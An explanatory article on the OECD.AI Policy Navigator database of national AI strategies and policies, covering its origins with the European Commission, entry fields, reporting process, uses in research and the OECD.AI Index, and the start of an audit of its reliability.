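# The EC-OECD database of national AI strategies and policies on OECD.AI

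## What is the database, and how did it come about?

The OECD.AI Policy Navigator is a public database of what governments and international organisations do about artificial intelligence (AI): the strategies they adopt, the research they fund, the laws and guidance they issue, and the bodies they set up to coordinate or oversee the work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, runs it on OECD.AI, the website of its AI Policy Observatory. In July 2025 it replaced an older database on the same site, the EC-OECD database of national AI policies, which the OECD had built jointly with the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU).

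Each entry in the database covers one policy initiative, which can be a strategy, programme, law, body or other public action. An initiative uses one or more policy instruments, such as grants, regulations or coordination bodies. Entries come from national contact points, the people or offices that governments name to report their policies to the OECD, and from OECD analysts, who also update existing ones. The Navigator has its own entry, where the OECD (2025) lists it as an active, non-binding intergovernmental initiative.

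The main users are officials, who can look up what other countries have put in their national AI strategies when drafting their own. The OECD also suggests using the Navigator to spot global trends and track how policy ideas spread between countries. Reporting is voluntary. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the documentation for a newer tool that draws on the Navigator, states that OECD staff do not vet submissions for effectiveness, so a policy's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

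### Why two institutions wanted it

The OECD's reason goes back to 22 May 2019, when its Council adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation contains ten principles, the OECD AI Principles. Five of them concern values:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
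- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The other five call on governments to invest in AI research and development, foster a digital ecosystem for AI (such as data and computing infrastructure), shape a policy environment that allows trustworthy AI to be put into use, build skills and prepare the labour market, and cooperate internationally. A country that formally accepts the Recommendation is called an Adherent, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. By December 2023 there were 46 Adherents: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

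The Council told the OECD committee in charge of digital policy to monitor implementation of the Recommendation and report back within five years. The OECD (2024) presented that report to ministers in May 2024. In it, the OECD named the survey of national AI policies that feeds the database as its main tool for tracking progress at the national level.

The Commission came to the same task through EU industrial and digital policy. In December 2018 it adopted the Coordinated Plan on AI, which it had drawn up with the Member States so that national and EU investments would reinforce each other. One of the plan's key actions was to encourage every Member State to write a national AI strategy (Van Roy, Rossetti and colleagues, 2021, *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*). The Commission gave the job of tracking these strategies to AI Watch, a monitoring service it also launched in December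 2018. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, developed AI Watch with DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy.

The European Commission and the OECD would otherwise have collected much the same information from many of the same ministries, so they pooled the work. The European Commission (2020) said the aim was to keep the information on AI Watch and OECD.AI "harmonized, consistent and up-to-date", and described the database as the first phase of the collaboration. The JRC and the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation collected the policies together. The JRC then analysed them for the AI Watch reports on Europe, with contributions from the OECD.

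### From a survey question to a separate survey

The Commission and the OECD were already asking governments about policy through the STIP survey, which covers science, technology and innovation policies and runs every two years. They publish the answers on a website called STIP Compass, which opened in April 2018. Several terms in the AI database were already in use there, including "policy initiative", "policy instrument" and "national contact point".

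The 2017 edition of the STIP survey had a question on AI in one of its add-on modules, which the organisers attach to a single edition when a topic bears on their current projects. In its plan for the 2019 edition, the OECD (2019) placed AI in a new module of seven questions on emerging trends, and asked governments which strategies and other initiatives, if any, "make up your national AI policy". The OECD prefilled the answers from the 2017 question so that contact points could correct and extend an existing list. It also added two policy instruments to the menu, one for regulatory oversight and ethical advice bodies and one for the regulation of emerging technologies, because the 2017 edition had captured regulation only weakly. Both additions were useful for AI because much of what governments do in this area is make rules and set up oversight bodies.

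Governments had from 8 July to 25 October 2019 to answer the survey. The OECD and the Commission planned to finish cleaning the data by 13 December and load it into STIP Compass a week later. OECD.AI opened on 27 February 2020 with more than 300 AI policies and strategies from nearly 60 countries. Given this timing, the survey is the most likely source of many of these entries, although the Commission did not mention it when announcing the launch.

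The database's later history is less clear. The OECD (2021) question list for the 2021 STIP survey has no question about national AI policy. AI appears only as an example, alongside neuro-technology and gene editing, in a question on the ethics of emerging technologies, and that year's add-on modules covered COVID-19 and the European Research Area. The OECD dates a separate survey of national AI policies to 2020. It invites contact points to report for this survey twice a year, whereas the STIP survey runs every two years.

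The AI question seems to have left the STIP survey and become a survey of its own. In both surveys, governments report policy initiatives, assign policy instruments to them, and fill in fields such as description, budget and target groups. But in June 2021, *EC-OECD monitoring of AI developments*, by the JRC official Desruelle (2021), still listed the "EC-OECD STIP Compass survey" among the sources of the AI Watch reports on national strategies. He may have meant the 2019 answers, or the new survey may have run on the STIP system for a while and kept the old name. The new survey's format clearly comes from the STIP survey, but the record is unclear on when and how the two separated administratively.

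The long build-up also explains why sources give two start dates for the database. In their foreword to the report by Van Roy and colleagues, the responsible directors at the JRC and the OECD wrote that they began building it in 2019, and the Navigator's entry for itself also gives 2019 as its start year. The public could use it only from February 2020, when the OECD opened OECD.AI at the first meeting of its network of AI experts.

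### Coverage since the launch

The database has grown about sevenfold since it opened.

| Date | Policy initiatives | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 (launch) | more than 300 | nearly 60 countries |
| Early 2021 | over 620 | over 60 countries and the EU |
| June 2021 | over 650 | over 60 countries |
| January 2024 | 1,020 | 70 jurisdictions |
| March 2025 | over 1,000 | 69 countries, territories and the EU |
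| July 2025 (relaunch) | over 1,300 | more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations |
| About June 2026 | 2,297 | more than 80 jurisdictions |

The launch figure comes from the European Commission. The early 2021 figure comes from *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), and the June 2021 figure from Van Roy and colleagues. The January 2024 count is from the OECD's report to ministers. The March 2025 count appeared on the front page of the old database, the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), a few months before the relaunch. The latest count comes from the documentation of the AI Policy Toolkit, a questionnaire and search tool that helps governments find gaps in their AI policies. The OECD did not date that count, but it presented the toolkit on 3 June 2026.

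Since the relaunch, the totals in the last column have included international organisations, which report through their own contact points. The Navigator lists United Nations initiatives, for example, including the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The rise from 70 jurisdictions to "more than 80" therefore does not mean that ten more governments joined. The OECD is inconsistent about what the "more than 80" covers, describing them as jurisdictions and organisations on the front page of the Navigator (2025) but as jurisdictions alone in the toolkit documentation.

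The number of initiatives should be interpreted with similar care, because some of its growth reflects better collecting rather than new policy. The number barely changed between January 2024 and March 2025, then rose by about 300 at the relaunch and by roughly another thousand in the year after. Before releasing the toolkit, the OECD searched for and uploaded missing initiatives so that each type of policy in the questionnaire would have a minimum number of examples from different regions. It is unknown how much of the increase came from that search.

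Adherents supplied most of the material, at least before the relaunch. The 46 Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of the 1,020 initiatives in the database in January 2024.

### The 2025 relaunch

The new database appears under two names, GAIIN (Global AI Initiatives Navigator) and the OECD.AI Policy Navigator. The OECD announced it as GAIIN on 10 July 2025. *Introducing GAIIN* (Price, 2025), a partial copy of the announcement posted the same day on infoDOCKET, a news site for librarians, uses that name throughout. The OECD later changed the name to "OECD.AI Policy Navigator" in the headline and most of the body of its own text, but GAIIN remains in one sentence and in the Navigator's entry for itself, which an OECD analyst last updated in December 2025.

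The OECD changed the database to make it simpler for contact points to submit and track policy information, and easier for everyone else to find it. It consulted both groups on the design. It advertised wider coverage, faster publication of updates, and a better layout with improved filters, but didn't say how much faster updates would be published.

The OECD also named two next steps. The first was a simpler submission form for contact points, which is now in place. Governments enter initiatives through an updated interface and see them on the site immediately, and analysts and contact points review them afterwards. The second was to add the initiatives from a project on the EU's Coordinated Plan.

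The OECD took stock of what Member States had done to carry out the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, mainly since its revision in 2021. The Commission funded the work under a contribution agreement between DG CONNECT and the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, all 27 Member States answered an online survey between July and October 2024, and 23 took part in follow-up interviews. The answers included 91 initiatives on AI in the public sector and 49 on mobility, which are clearly suitable for the Navigator.

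It is unclear whether the OECD has loaded the EU project's data. The database's total has grown by enough to include it. But when the OECD explained in its toolkit documentation how initiatives are added to the Navigator, it mentioned submissions by contact points and its own search for missing initiatives, not the EU project. Until the OECD confirms the import, it is safer to treat it as only planned.

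### The Commission's part today

In March 2025 the OECD still asked users to cite the old database as "powered by EC/OECD (2021)". The suggested citation for the Navigator names only OECD.AI, so the joint product appears to have become an OECD product.

A citation line is weak evidence that the arrangement changed, and the OECD's *Partners* page still lists the Commission as a contributor to the national AI policies and strategies on OECD.AI. However, the page is undated, and its wording may be older than the relaunch.

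In May 2026, the European Commission (2026) described its work with the OECD under the contribution agreement. They had been assessing how Member States carry out the Coordinated Plan, estimating public and private investment in AI, and studying the uptake of AI in sectors such as health and agriculture. The Commission is using the review of national policies as a baseline for talks among Member States on updating their plans, and the method for estimating investment will go into a planned AI Observatory. The Commission did not mention the database. This suggests that it still works closely with the OECD on monitoring AI policy and pays for some of that work, but any role it has in running the Navigator is no longer visible.

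## What does an entry record, and how do governments report it?

An entry in the database is a completed form. The OECD has changed the form more than once, but many of its fields come from the STIP survey.

### The original form

In the STIP survey, officials answer most questions by listing policy initiatives and filling in one form for each. In the 2021 edition, the OECD marked eight fields as mandatory:

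- name in English
- start year
- short description
- objectives
- policy instruments
- target groups, which the form calls "direct beneficiaries"
- responsible organisation
- estimated yearly budget

Officials could also add the initiative's original name, an acronym, web links, an end year, background, and any larger "parent" initiative. The end year did not apply if they marked the initiative as a structural reform, such as a new law or ministry.

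Officials reported the budget by choosing one of seven bands, from less than €1 million to more than €500 million a year, or by entering an amount in their own currency. The field was mandatory, but they could also answer "Don't know" or "Not applicable", so an entry might not include a figure. The bands are also wide, so programmes costing €110 million and €490 million a year fall into the same one.

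The menu of target groups has 31 options, covering research institutions, researchers and students, firms by size and age, intermediaries such as start-up incubators, government bodies, individuals such as entrepreneurs and investors, and social groups such as women. It clearly comes from innovation policy. It separates firms less than a year old from those aged one to five, but has no option for consumers, patients or people affected by automated decisions, whom much AI regulation is meant to protect.

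The form ends with two optional fields on evaluation: a yes/no box and a link to the results. If an official leaves the box blank, a reader can't tell whether nobody has evaluated the initiative or the official skipped the question.

### What the AI survey kept and added

The survey of national AI policies kept the description, budget, target groups, policy instruments and evaluation box. In guidance for contact points updated in February 2023, the OECD set out three questions, each of which governments answer by listing initiatives:

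- What bodies and arrangements coordinate and monitor AI policy across government?
- What initiatives carry out the five OECD AI Principles addressed to governments?
- What initiatives deal with ethical challenges such as fairness, transparency and safety?

Contact points also select the OECD AI Principles and policy areas that each initiative addresses, and report whether it received private funding. The STIP form had none of these three fields. Because contact points choose the principles themselves, a count of initiatives per principle partly reflects how governments prefer to describe their policies.

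The guidance defines AI policy broadly. A data protection law or a quantum computing programme qualifies if it mentions AI or a related field such as automated decision-making. Governments lead most of the initiatives, but contact points can also report partnerships in which a government participates but does not lead.

Old programmes can qualify, so the start year, which is the year a programme began, may be long before it had anything to do with AI. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, a review of the old database, discusses an Italian programme that began in 1969.

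### How instruments are classified

The 2021 STIP survey had 28 policy instruments in five categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Governance | strategies, coordination bodies, formal consultations |
| Direct financial support | research grants, fellowships, equity financing |
| Indirect financial support | tax relief for research, debt guarantees |
| Collaborative infrastructures | research facilities, access to datasets |
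| Guidance, regulation and incentives | technology regulation, business advice, prizes |

The AI survey had 25 instruments in four groups: governance; financial support; AI enablers and other incentives; and guidance and regulation. Contact points had to choose at least one instrument for each initiative, using the closest match if none fitted exactly. The OECD warned them that an initiative without an instrument was less likely to appear in searches. The right choice was "National strategies, agendas and plans" for a national AI strategy and "Emerging AI-related regulation" for a new rule on automated decision-making.

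Most initiatives combine several instruments, which leaves contact points some freedom in how they group instruments into initiatives. For example, if a government adopts a strategy, funds research centres under it and appoints an advisory council, its contact point could report one initiative with three instruments or three initiatives with one instrument each.

Some instruments are also very broad. The STIP definition of technology regulation covers everything from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is binding law, to scientific codes of conduct, so a count of "regulation" in the STIP data would combine very different things.

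The STIP survey had follow-up questions that could separate some of these cases. For a strategy, officials rated how strongly it directed other public bodies on a four-step scale, from only informing them about the strategy to dictating their activities or budgets. But officials spent a lot of time providing this detail, and few people used it. For the 2025 edition, the OECD (2024) proposed dropping 66 of the 117 follow-up questions.

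### How governance bodies enter the database

The database records a council, agency or task force as a policy initiative, just like a law or a grant programme. In the STIP survey, the instrument chosen for the entry shows what kind of body it is. *Horizontal coordination bodies* keep the work of different ministries and levels of government consistent. *Regulatory oversight and ethical advice bodies*, one of two instruments the OECD added in 2019, assess, monitor or advise on rules. The OECD's examples are data protection authorities and bioethics committees. A third instrument covers the creation or reform of a public body, so a new AI office could fit under two instruments.

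Bodies with the same label can have different powers. A coordination body may decide budgets, or it may only give ministries a chance to meet. The STIP follow-up questions cover the body's powers, who sits on it, whom it reports to and whether it publishes its discussions or reports. Officials also record whether an oversight body monitors compliance or only gives advice.

The Navigator still lists bodies together with other initiatives. On 30 November 2026, its list included an AI advisory group in Canberra and a healthcare AI task force in Indonesia, along with a municipal regulation from Argentina and Canada's new national strategy. The OECD's own Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) also has an entry.

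Eleven of the 20 initiatives shown that day were AI tools or services that governments use or are developing, rather than policies about AI. They included a Turkish system for marking exam answers and a British tool for analysing responses to public consultations. Twenty entries are too few to estimate the share of such tools in the whole database, but tools like these probably account for some of its recent growth.

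The OECD's *Global Call for AI in Government* (2026) is one possible source. It invited use cases, policies and technical tools through a separate online form until 20 March 2026, and the OECD planned to publish selected examples in a repository on AI in government.

### What the Navigator changed

The Navigator has several fields that the STIP form lacked. The comparison below is based on individual entries, which do not all have the same fields.

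| Subject | STIP form, 2021 | Navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Text | short description, objectives, background | short description, initiative overview |
| Dates | start and end year | start and end year |
| Who is affected | target groups | target sectors |
| Kind of action | policy instruments | category and initiative type |
| Budget | yearly band, or amount in national currency | yearly amount in euros |
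| Evaluation | yes/no, link | yes/no, whether results are public, files |
| Status | no field | for example, active or proposed |
| Legal force | no field | binding or non-binding |
| OECD AI Principles | no field | principles addressed |
| History of the entry | no field | who added and last updated it, and when |

The binding field is an improvement because it separates laws from guidance that would otherwise share a label. The status field lets users exclude plans that have not started. For example, the OECD (2025) lists its own AI Index as "Proposed or under development".

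The form for the Global Call has many of the same labels as these fields, so it gives a good idea of their options, though the form that contact points use may differ. An inactive initiative can be marked as completed, discontinued or never started. The menu of initiative types has 33 options in three groups: "enablers" such as funding and computing power, "guardrails" such as laws and impact assessments, and a smaller group for events, reports and cooperation. The short description is limited to 500 characters and the overview to 3,000. The form also has fields for results and lessons learned, but none for the budget.

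### Two entries in practice

The *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2025) is one of the fuller entries. According to its short description, the Canadian government is giving C$125 million to CIFAR, a research institute, to attract academic talent and train more AI researchers. The overview gives the reasons for the strategy and lists five objectives, including linking the research centres in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto-Waterloo. The responsible organisation is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal ministry.

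The remaining fields are harder to interpret. The listed budget is €7 million a year, or roughly C$11 million. At that rate, C$125 million would last about eleven years, and the entry has no explanation of the difference. The evaluation field contains "Yes", but the field for whether the results are public contains "No", so readers can't check the findings.

The description is also out of date. It presents the C$125 million announced in Canada's 2017 budget as current funding, although an OECD analyst updated the entry on 25 November 2026. By then Canada had launched a new national strategy, which has a separate entry.

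France's *National Strategy on AI* (2025) has a similar problem with its budget. The description gives €1.85 billion for 2018–22, and the overview gives about €1 billion for 2022–25. The budget field contains €500 million a year, which is more than the annual average for either phase. That figure is also the boundary between the top two STIP bands, so the OECD may have converted an old band into what looks like an exact amount.

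The Navigator's entry on itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), is much less detailed. It has a short description, category, status and start year, but its type is "Other" and its overview is just "To be determined".

According to the entry, a national contact point added it on 9 July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated it on 25 December 2025. The Canadian, French and AI Index entries have the same "added" date, the day before the OECD announced the relaunch. This is almost certainly when the OECD moved its old data into the new system, not when a government first reported the policy. The French entry also has the same Christmas Day update, which suggests an automatic or bulk change, so a recent "updated" date is weak evidence that anyone has checked the text.

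### The reporting routine

A government first appoints one or more contact points. Under the 2023 guidance, the contact points then emailed the OECD to ask for a link to the AI survey. The OECD said in 2024 that it invited them twice a year to report new developments.

Contact points also review their country's earlier entries and can correct them. In the STIP survey, the OECD similarly fills in the previous answers and asks contact points to confirm or change them. The OECD has kept the questions fairly stable since 2017 partly for this reason. Prefilling saves work, but old text stays in place unless someone notices it.

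The STIP survey shows most clearly how ministries contribute. For the 2019 edition, the OECD let contact points create accounts for officials elsewhere in government and sent them a weekly email listing changes, with links to the affected initiatives.

Germany's research ministry has given the STIP work to DLR Projektträger, which manages research programmes for public bodies. In *Data management for science, technology and innovation policy*, DLR Projektträger says it finds suitable initiatives and drafts the texts. It then consults the federal ministries and research organisations concerned, enters the approved initiatives and checks their quality. It is unclear whether Germany reports to the AI database in the same way.

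In the FAQ for its *AI Policy Toolkit*, the OECD tells countries to submit new and updated initiatives through the Navigator's simplified interface. The Navigator publishes entries before they are reviewed, whereas in the 2019 STIP survey the OECD and the Commission set aside seven weeks to clean the answers before publishing them. A new entry may therefore be online for some time before anyone at the OECD has read it. Contact points still validate their country's data twice a year, according to the OECD.

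The FAQ says that analysts and contact points have "vetted" the Navigator's initiatives. The OECD does not assess whether policies work, so this can only mean that they checked the entry itself. The toolkit documentation gives no criteria for that check.

### Finding, downloading and citing the data

Visitors can filter the Navigator's list or choose a country. The page *AI initiatives from Canada*, for example, gives a short description and start year for each initiative. The other fields are on each initiative's own page.

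Some entries also have official documents attached. In mid-2026 the database had 1,091 documents for 2,297 initiatives, so many entries have no policy text that readers can check the summary against.

Downloading the data seems to have become harder. In April 2024, users of the old database could download every policy as a spreadsheet file (CSV), according to *AI Policy Observatory* (Downes, 2024). In September 2026, the text of the Navigator's front page had no mention of a download. Researchers who need the full dataset could ask the OECD whether it can supply one.

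The OECD asks users to cite the database as "OECD.AI (2025), OECD.AI Policy Navigator", followed by the date of access and the web address. The year stays at 2025 even though the contents keep changing, so only the access date identifies the version cited. Anyone who relies on an entry should also save a copy of it.

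## What has the database been used to find out?

Most of the published analysis comes from the OECD and the European Commission, which built the database and used it to compare how governments organise AI policy, which sectors they favour, and how well their policies match the OECD AI Principles. Independent researchers seem to use OECD.AI mainly as a reference or to find strategy documents, and few have analysed the entries themselves.

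### How governments organise AI policy

*State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021) examined how countries were following the five principles addressed to governments. Its two main sources were the database and 24 case studies that an OECD working group discussed at online meetings. It is often unclear which source a finding comes from, but the comparisons of governance arrangements, public consultations and target sectors clearly draw on the database.

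They sorted governance arrangements into four models.

| Model | Examples in 2021 |
|---|---|
| An existing ministry or agency takes charge | Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications; Russia's Ministry of Economic Development |
| A new body coordinates AI policy | Singapore's National AI Office; Serbia's AI Council; the UK's Office for AI |
| A group of experts advises the government | Canada's Advisory Council on AI; Spain's AI Advisory Council; the UK's AI Council |
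| A body oversees or advises on AI and data ethics | Germany's Data Ethics Commission; New Zealand's Data Ethics Advisory Group; the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |

The models overlap because a government can use several at once, as the UK did. At least ten countries had also made more than one ministry responsible for coordination, and in Germany the ministries for research, economic affairs and labour wrote the strategy together.

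Some bodies are also hard to classify. Galindo-Romero and colleagues listed Japan's AI Strategy Implementation Council as an expert group, although they described its job as coordinating the strategy. They listed Egypt's National Council for AI as a new coordination body, but the OECD's 2024 report to ministers used it as an example of countries working through existing ministries and joint committees. The four models are useful to officials considering how to set up AI governance, but a count of countries per model would mean little because the examples given for each are only a selection.

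They gave no figures on public consultation but found that governments most often used expert groups, workshops and seminars. Their most detailed example came from a presentation by Chilean officials, not from the database. Chile had held 69 regional workshops and 15 webinars, and more than 7,000 people attended the webinars.

### Sectors and budgets

The comparison of sectors is more systematic, using a grid of 21 countries and 16 sectors with a tick wherever a country's AI policies target a sector. All 21 countries have a tick for health care and nearly all have one for mobility and transport, but only three have one for finance.

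The grid omits Canada and Germany because their strategies do not focus much on particular sectors. Leaving them out makes governments look more selective than they are.

The report uses data taken from the database in April 2020, 14 months before the OECD published the report. The grid includes Hungary and Poland, although Hungary didn't publish its strategy until September 2020 and Poland until December 2020. Their ticks probably come from drafts or other policies, unless they were added later. A tick also has the same weight whether a government mentions a sector briefly or funds a large programme in it.

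The source line under the grid cites "STIP Compass (database)", which is further evidence that many of the first entries came from the 2019 STIP survey.

Budgets were harder to compare. Galindo-Romero and colleagues put yearly public spending on AI at more than US$2 billion in the United States, about US$1 billion in Japan, and about US$500 million each in Korea, Spain and the UK. They put it at less than US$1 million each in Greece, Lithuania and Portugal. They gave no source for these figures, which may not come from the database's budget field.

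The figure for Spain conflicts with another in the same report, which puts Spain's planned investment at €600 million over 2021–23, or €200 million a year. The report warned that there were no official or comparable estimates of public investment in non-defence AI research, and that many governments did not break their budgets down by year. The range shows that spending differs enormously between countries, but it can't be used to rank them.

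### Tracking the OECD AI Principles

The OECD has also used the database to track how governments regulate AI. In 2021, Galindo-Romero and colleagues found that most relied on voluntary measures such as ethical guidelines, technical standards and codes of conduct. In January 2021, there were no binding rules written specifically for AI systems as a whole, though some governments had them for particular uses, such as driverless cars.

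The OECD updated this work in *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on* (2023), using initiatives that countries had reported by May 2023. The report covered national strategies, the bodies that oversee them, expert advisory groups, and arrangements for monitoring and evaluation. It also discussed ethics frameworks, AI-specific rules and regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where firms can test new systems. It gave policy examples for all ten AI Principles, whereas the 2021 report had focused on the five addressed to governments. These examples alone don't show how common a policy is.

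In its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD used the database to support its conclusion that Adherents were carrying out the Recommendation. It counted 41 of the 46 Adherents with a national AI strategy and three more that were developing one. It also compared the strategies with the Principles and found that most covered inclusive growth and human-centred values, and that most had sections matching all five principles addressed to governments. Research and skills were among the main priorities. The OECD concluded that the many initiatives, and their close fit with the Principles, "demonstrate Adherents' commitment" to implementing them.

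This is good evidence that governments were active on AI and that their priorities overlapped with the Principles, but much weaker evidence that the Principles influenced them. Canada, Finland, Japan and the UK were developing strategies around 2017, two years before the OECD adopted the Principles. The Principles are also so broad that almost any AI programme would match at least one. For example, a government that funds an AI laboratory is acting in line with the principle on research investment, even if its officials don't know the principle exists.

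The texts of laws and strategies gave the OECD better evidence of influence. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their strategies drew on the Principles.

The OECD also needed information that the database did not provide, so in December 2023 it sent government delegates a separate questionnaire asking about difficulties in implementation and whether the Principles were still relevant. It noted in the report that monitoring and evaluation of national strategies was still rare, so many governments probably did not know how well their own strategies were working.

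### The Commission's comparison of European countries

The Commission wanted to help Member States compare their strategies and find areas for cooperation. For the 2021 AI Watch report, Van Roy and colleagues used the database and information from governments to compare the EU countries, Norway and Switzerland. They sorted policies into five areas:

- human capital, such as education and training
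- "from the lab to the market", which covers research, business innovation and testing
- networking, including partnerships and efforts to attract foreign talent
- regulation, including ethical guidelines and standards
- infrastructure for data and telecommunications

The report also reviewed policies on using AI to tackle climate change and COVID-19. Government representatives commented on the information about their countries and then formally validated it. This would have caught factual errors, but it also gave governments a say in how the report described them.

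By June 2021, 20 of the 27 EU Member States and Norway had published national AI strategies. The other seven Member States were finalising theirs, and Switzerland did not plan to have one. All the governments supported education reforms to expand AI teaching, and all the strategies mentioned repositories of public data.

The strategies differed more in how specific they were. Bulgaria, Estonia and Hungary had action plans with milestones and deadlines, while Slovakia included AI in a wider digital strategy.

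The most common priority sectors were manufacturing, agriculture, health care, transport and energy. Health care and transport were also the leading sectors in the OECD's grid. Both analyses used the same database and some of the same countries, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

Van Roy and colleagues called their report a starting point and said that understanding the policies' economic and social effects would require more detailed work on each country.

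The Commission's next report, the 2022 edition, moved away from the database and did not list it as a source. Jorge Ricart, Van Roy and colleagues mainly reviewed the strategies themselves and related national plans. They also used the 2021 edition, so some of the database's content may have reached the new report indirectly. The OECD co-published the 2021 edition but not the 2022 one.

| | 2021 edition | 2022 edition |
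|---|---|---|
| Main sources | EC-OECD database, information from governments | national strategies, related plans, EU-funded recovery plans, earlier JRC reports |
| Structure | five policy areas, plus climate and COVID-19 | goals of the EU's revised Coordinated Plan |
| Check by governments | feedback and formal validation | feedback on the complete draft |
| Published strategies | 20 Member States and Norway | 23 Member States and Norway |

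The new method produced more precise results. The researchers turned the text of the plans into tables showing which countries pursued each goal, then compared the countries. They could report, for example, that 12 countries had at least one national centre of excellence for AI research and eight more had committed to creating one. The 2021 edition more often used "most" or "several" instead of giving the number of countries with a policy.

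### Independent research

Academic papers that analyse the database's entries are hard to find. Several recent papers on national AI strategies refer to OECD.AI, but they may not have used its records as data.

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) cites the OECD.AI repository, but the study's data are the strategies themselves. The researchers coded the texts for aims and measures such as becoming a regional leader in AI, training more highly skilled workers, and increasing the number of national databases. They also recorded the language of each non-English strategy.

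*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), a study of the policy instruments in national strategies, also cites OECD.AI. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) cites the database as well as Mexican and Korean strategy documents stored on OECD.AI, so the site is also useful as a library for this kind of work.

Researchers who study the content of a strategy need the full document, and a database entry has only a summary. Entries are more useful for questions about many policies at once, such as which types of policy exist in a region.

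*Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* uses the entries as data to examine the old database itself. A more practical use is the interactive map that the economics consultancy Oxera (2026) publishes to track AI policy developments in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). For the January 2026 edition, Oxera took most of its data from the Navigator on 11 December 2025 and added policies that the Navigator lacked.

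In that edition, Oxera added ten policies that were either guidance on implementing laws or voluntary principles for trustworthy AI. Seven of them, from Belgium, Croatia, Finland, Poland and Slovakia, were new to the OECD's database, though not necessarily new policies.

For the June 2026 edition of the map, Oxera also checked whether the policies were current, relevant and complete, and replaced some titles and links with newer or more authoritative ones. The OECD had not classified the EU-level policies by type, so Oxera did this by hand using the OECD's categories. The map shows that outsiders can build a regional overview from the Navigator, but they need to check and add to the records first.

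### The OECD.AI Index

In February 2026, the OECD (2026) published *The OECD.AI Index*, the technical paper for a new set of country scores. The Index covers only OECD member countries for now. Its 28 indicators are grouped into five components, one for each of the principles addressed to governments.

The scores are easier to analyse than descriptions of policies. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a paper on AI sovereignty, compares France's and the United States' scores on each component with the median of 38 countries. China is one of the paper's three cases, but it is not in the Index. The paper uses OECD.AI data, but not the database's policy records.

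It is unclear whether the Index uses those records. The OECD says on the Index's website that it combined existing indicators from OECD.AI with new ones, but does not mention the Navigator. OECD.AI also publishes other kinds of data, so the existing indicators may not come from policy entries.

The OECD's descriptions of the Index don't settle the question either. The OECD says on the Index's website that the Index focuses on AI-related policies and institutions, among other things, but says in the AI Policy Toolkit's FAQ that the Index measures what policies produce, such as investment and research output.

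If the Index used counts of Navigator entries, a country could raise its score by reporting more policies without adopting any new ones. The OECD says the Index is not meant as a ranking. It also warns against reading too much into changes from one year to the next, because the indicators and data may change.

### The AI Policy Toolkit

The first part of the AI Policy Toolkit is a questionnaire on six areas, including governance, data, computing power and skills. The OECD drew up its list of possible policies partly from what governments had submitted to the Navigator. For each policy, officials choose "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented".

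The Toolkit identifies gaps from these answers rather than from the country's entries in the Navigator. This is sensible, because a policy may exist even if nobody has reported it. But a "No/Don't know" answer has a similar problem, because the official may not have heard of a policy that exists. The answers stay private, so they don't add to the public database.

The second part searches for examples of other countries' policies. The OECD prepares them in several steps:

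1. Software collects the Navigator's entries and attached documents, and divides the text into short passages.
2. A language model converts each passage, with details such as the country and responsible organisation, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software finds passages whose meaning is close to a description of the policy in question.
4. Several other language models check whether the results are relevant, and OECD analysts review any that the system flags.
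5. Users see a limited number of approved examples, starting with countries in their own United Nations regional group.

A ministry updating its national AI strategy might learn from the questionnaire that its country has an AI body but no formal oversight mechanism. It could then look up oversight mechanisms in nearby countries and contact the organisations responsible for them.

Users can also ask questions about one document at a time, and the system displays the relevant pages beside each answer. The OECD chose this design because summaries of several documents can lose context and are harder to check. It still advises users to check answers by hand before making important decisions, because language models can produce false information.

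The Toolkit depends heavily on which policies are in the Navigator. The OECD acknowledges that the Toolkit may have too few examples for some topics, particularly from lower-income and non-OECD countries. Officials in those countries may therefore find few examples from governments with similar resources. The OECD is adding more, but when it wrote the FAQ, new Navigator entries did not yet appear in the Toolkit automatically.

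Officials tried out parts of the Toolkit in workshops and interviews, but the OECD did not formally test the whole system with users before the first release. It planned to do so in the second half of 2026.

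## How reliable is the database for comparing countries?

Users can compare countries fairly only if the entries are accurate and governments report their policies in similar ways. The most detailed check of the old database, Susan Aaronson's *Building Trust in AI* (2023), found problems with both. Aaronson studies trade and data governance at George Washington University and carried out the check for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The review of Italian and other old programmes mentioned earlier, *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, is an excerpt from the same paper.

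Aaronson called OECD.AI the world's best source of information on public AI policy, but complained that she could not confirm all of its information.

### What the audit found

Aaronson and a research assistant, Emily Tyler, worked through the site between April and August 2022. They listed every initiative, sorted the list by type and compared it with national sources. When a government had marked an initiative as evaluated, Aaronson looked for the evaluation and judged whether it was useful, credible and independent.

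On 25 August 2022, the database had 814 initiatives from 61 countries and the EU. Four were duplicates and about 30 were blank, which left 780. The official total was therefore about 4% too high.

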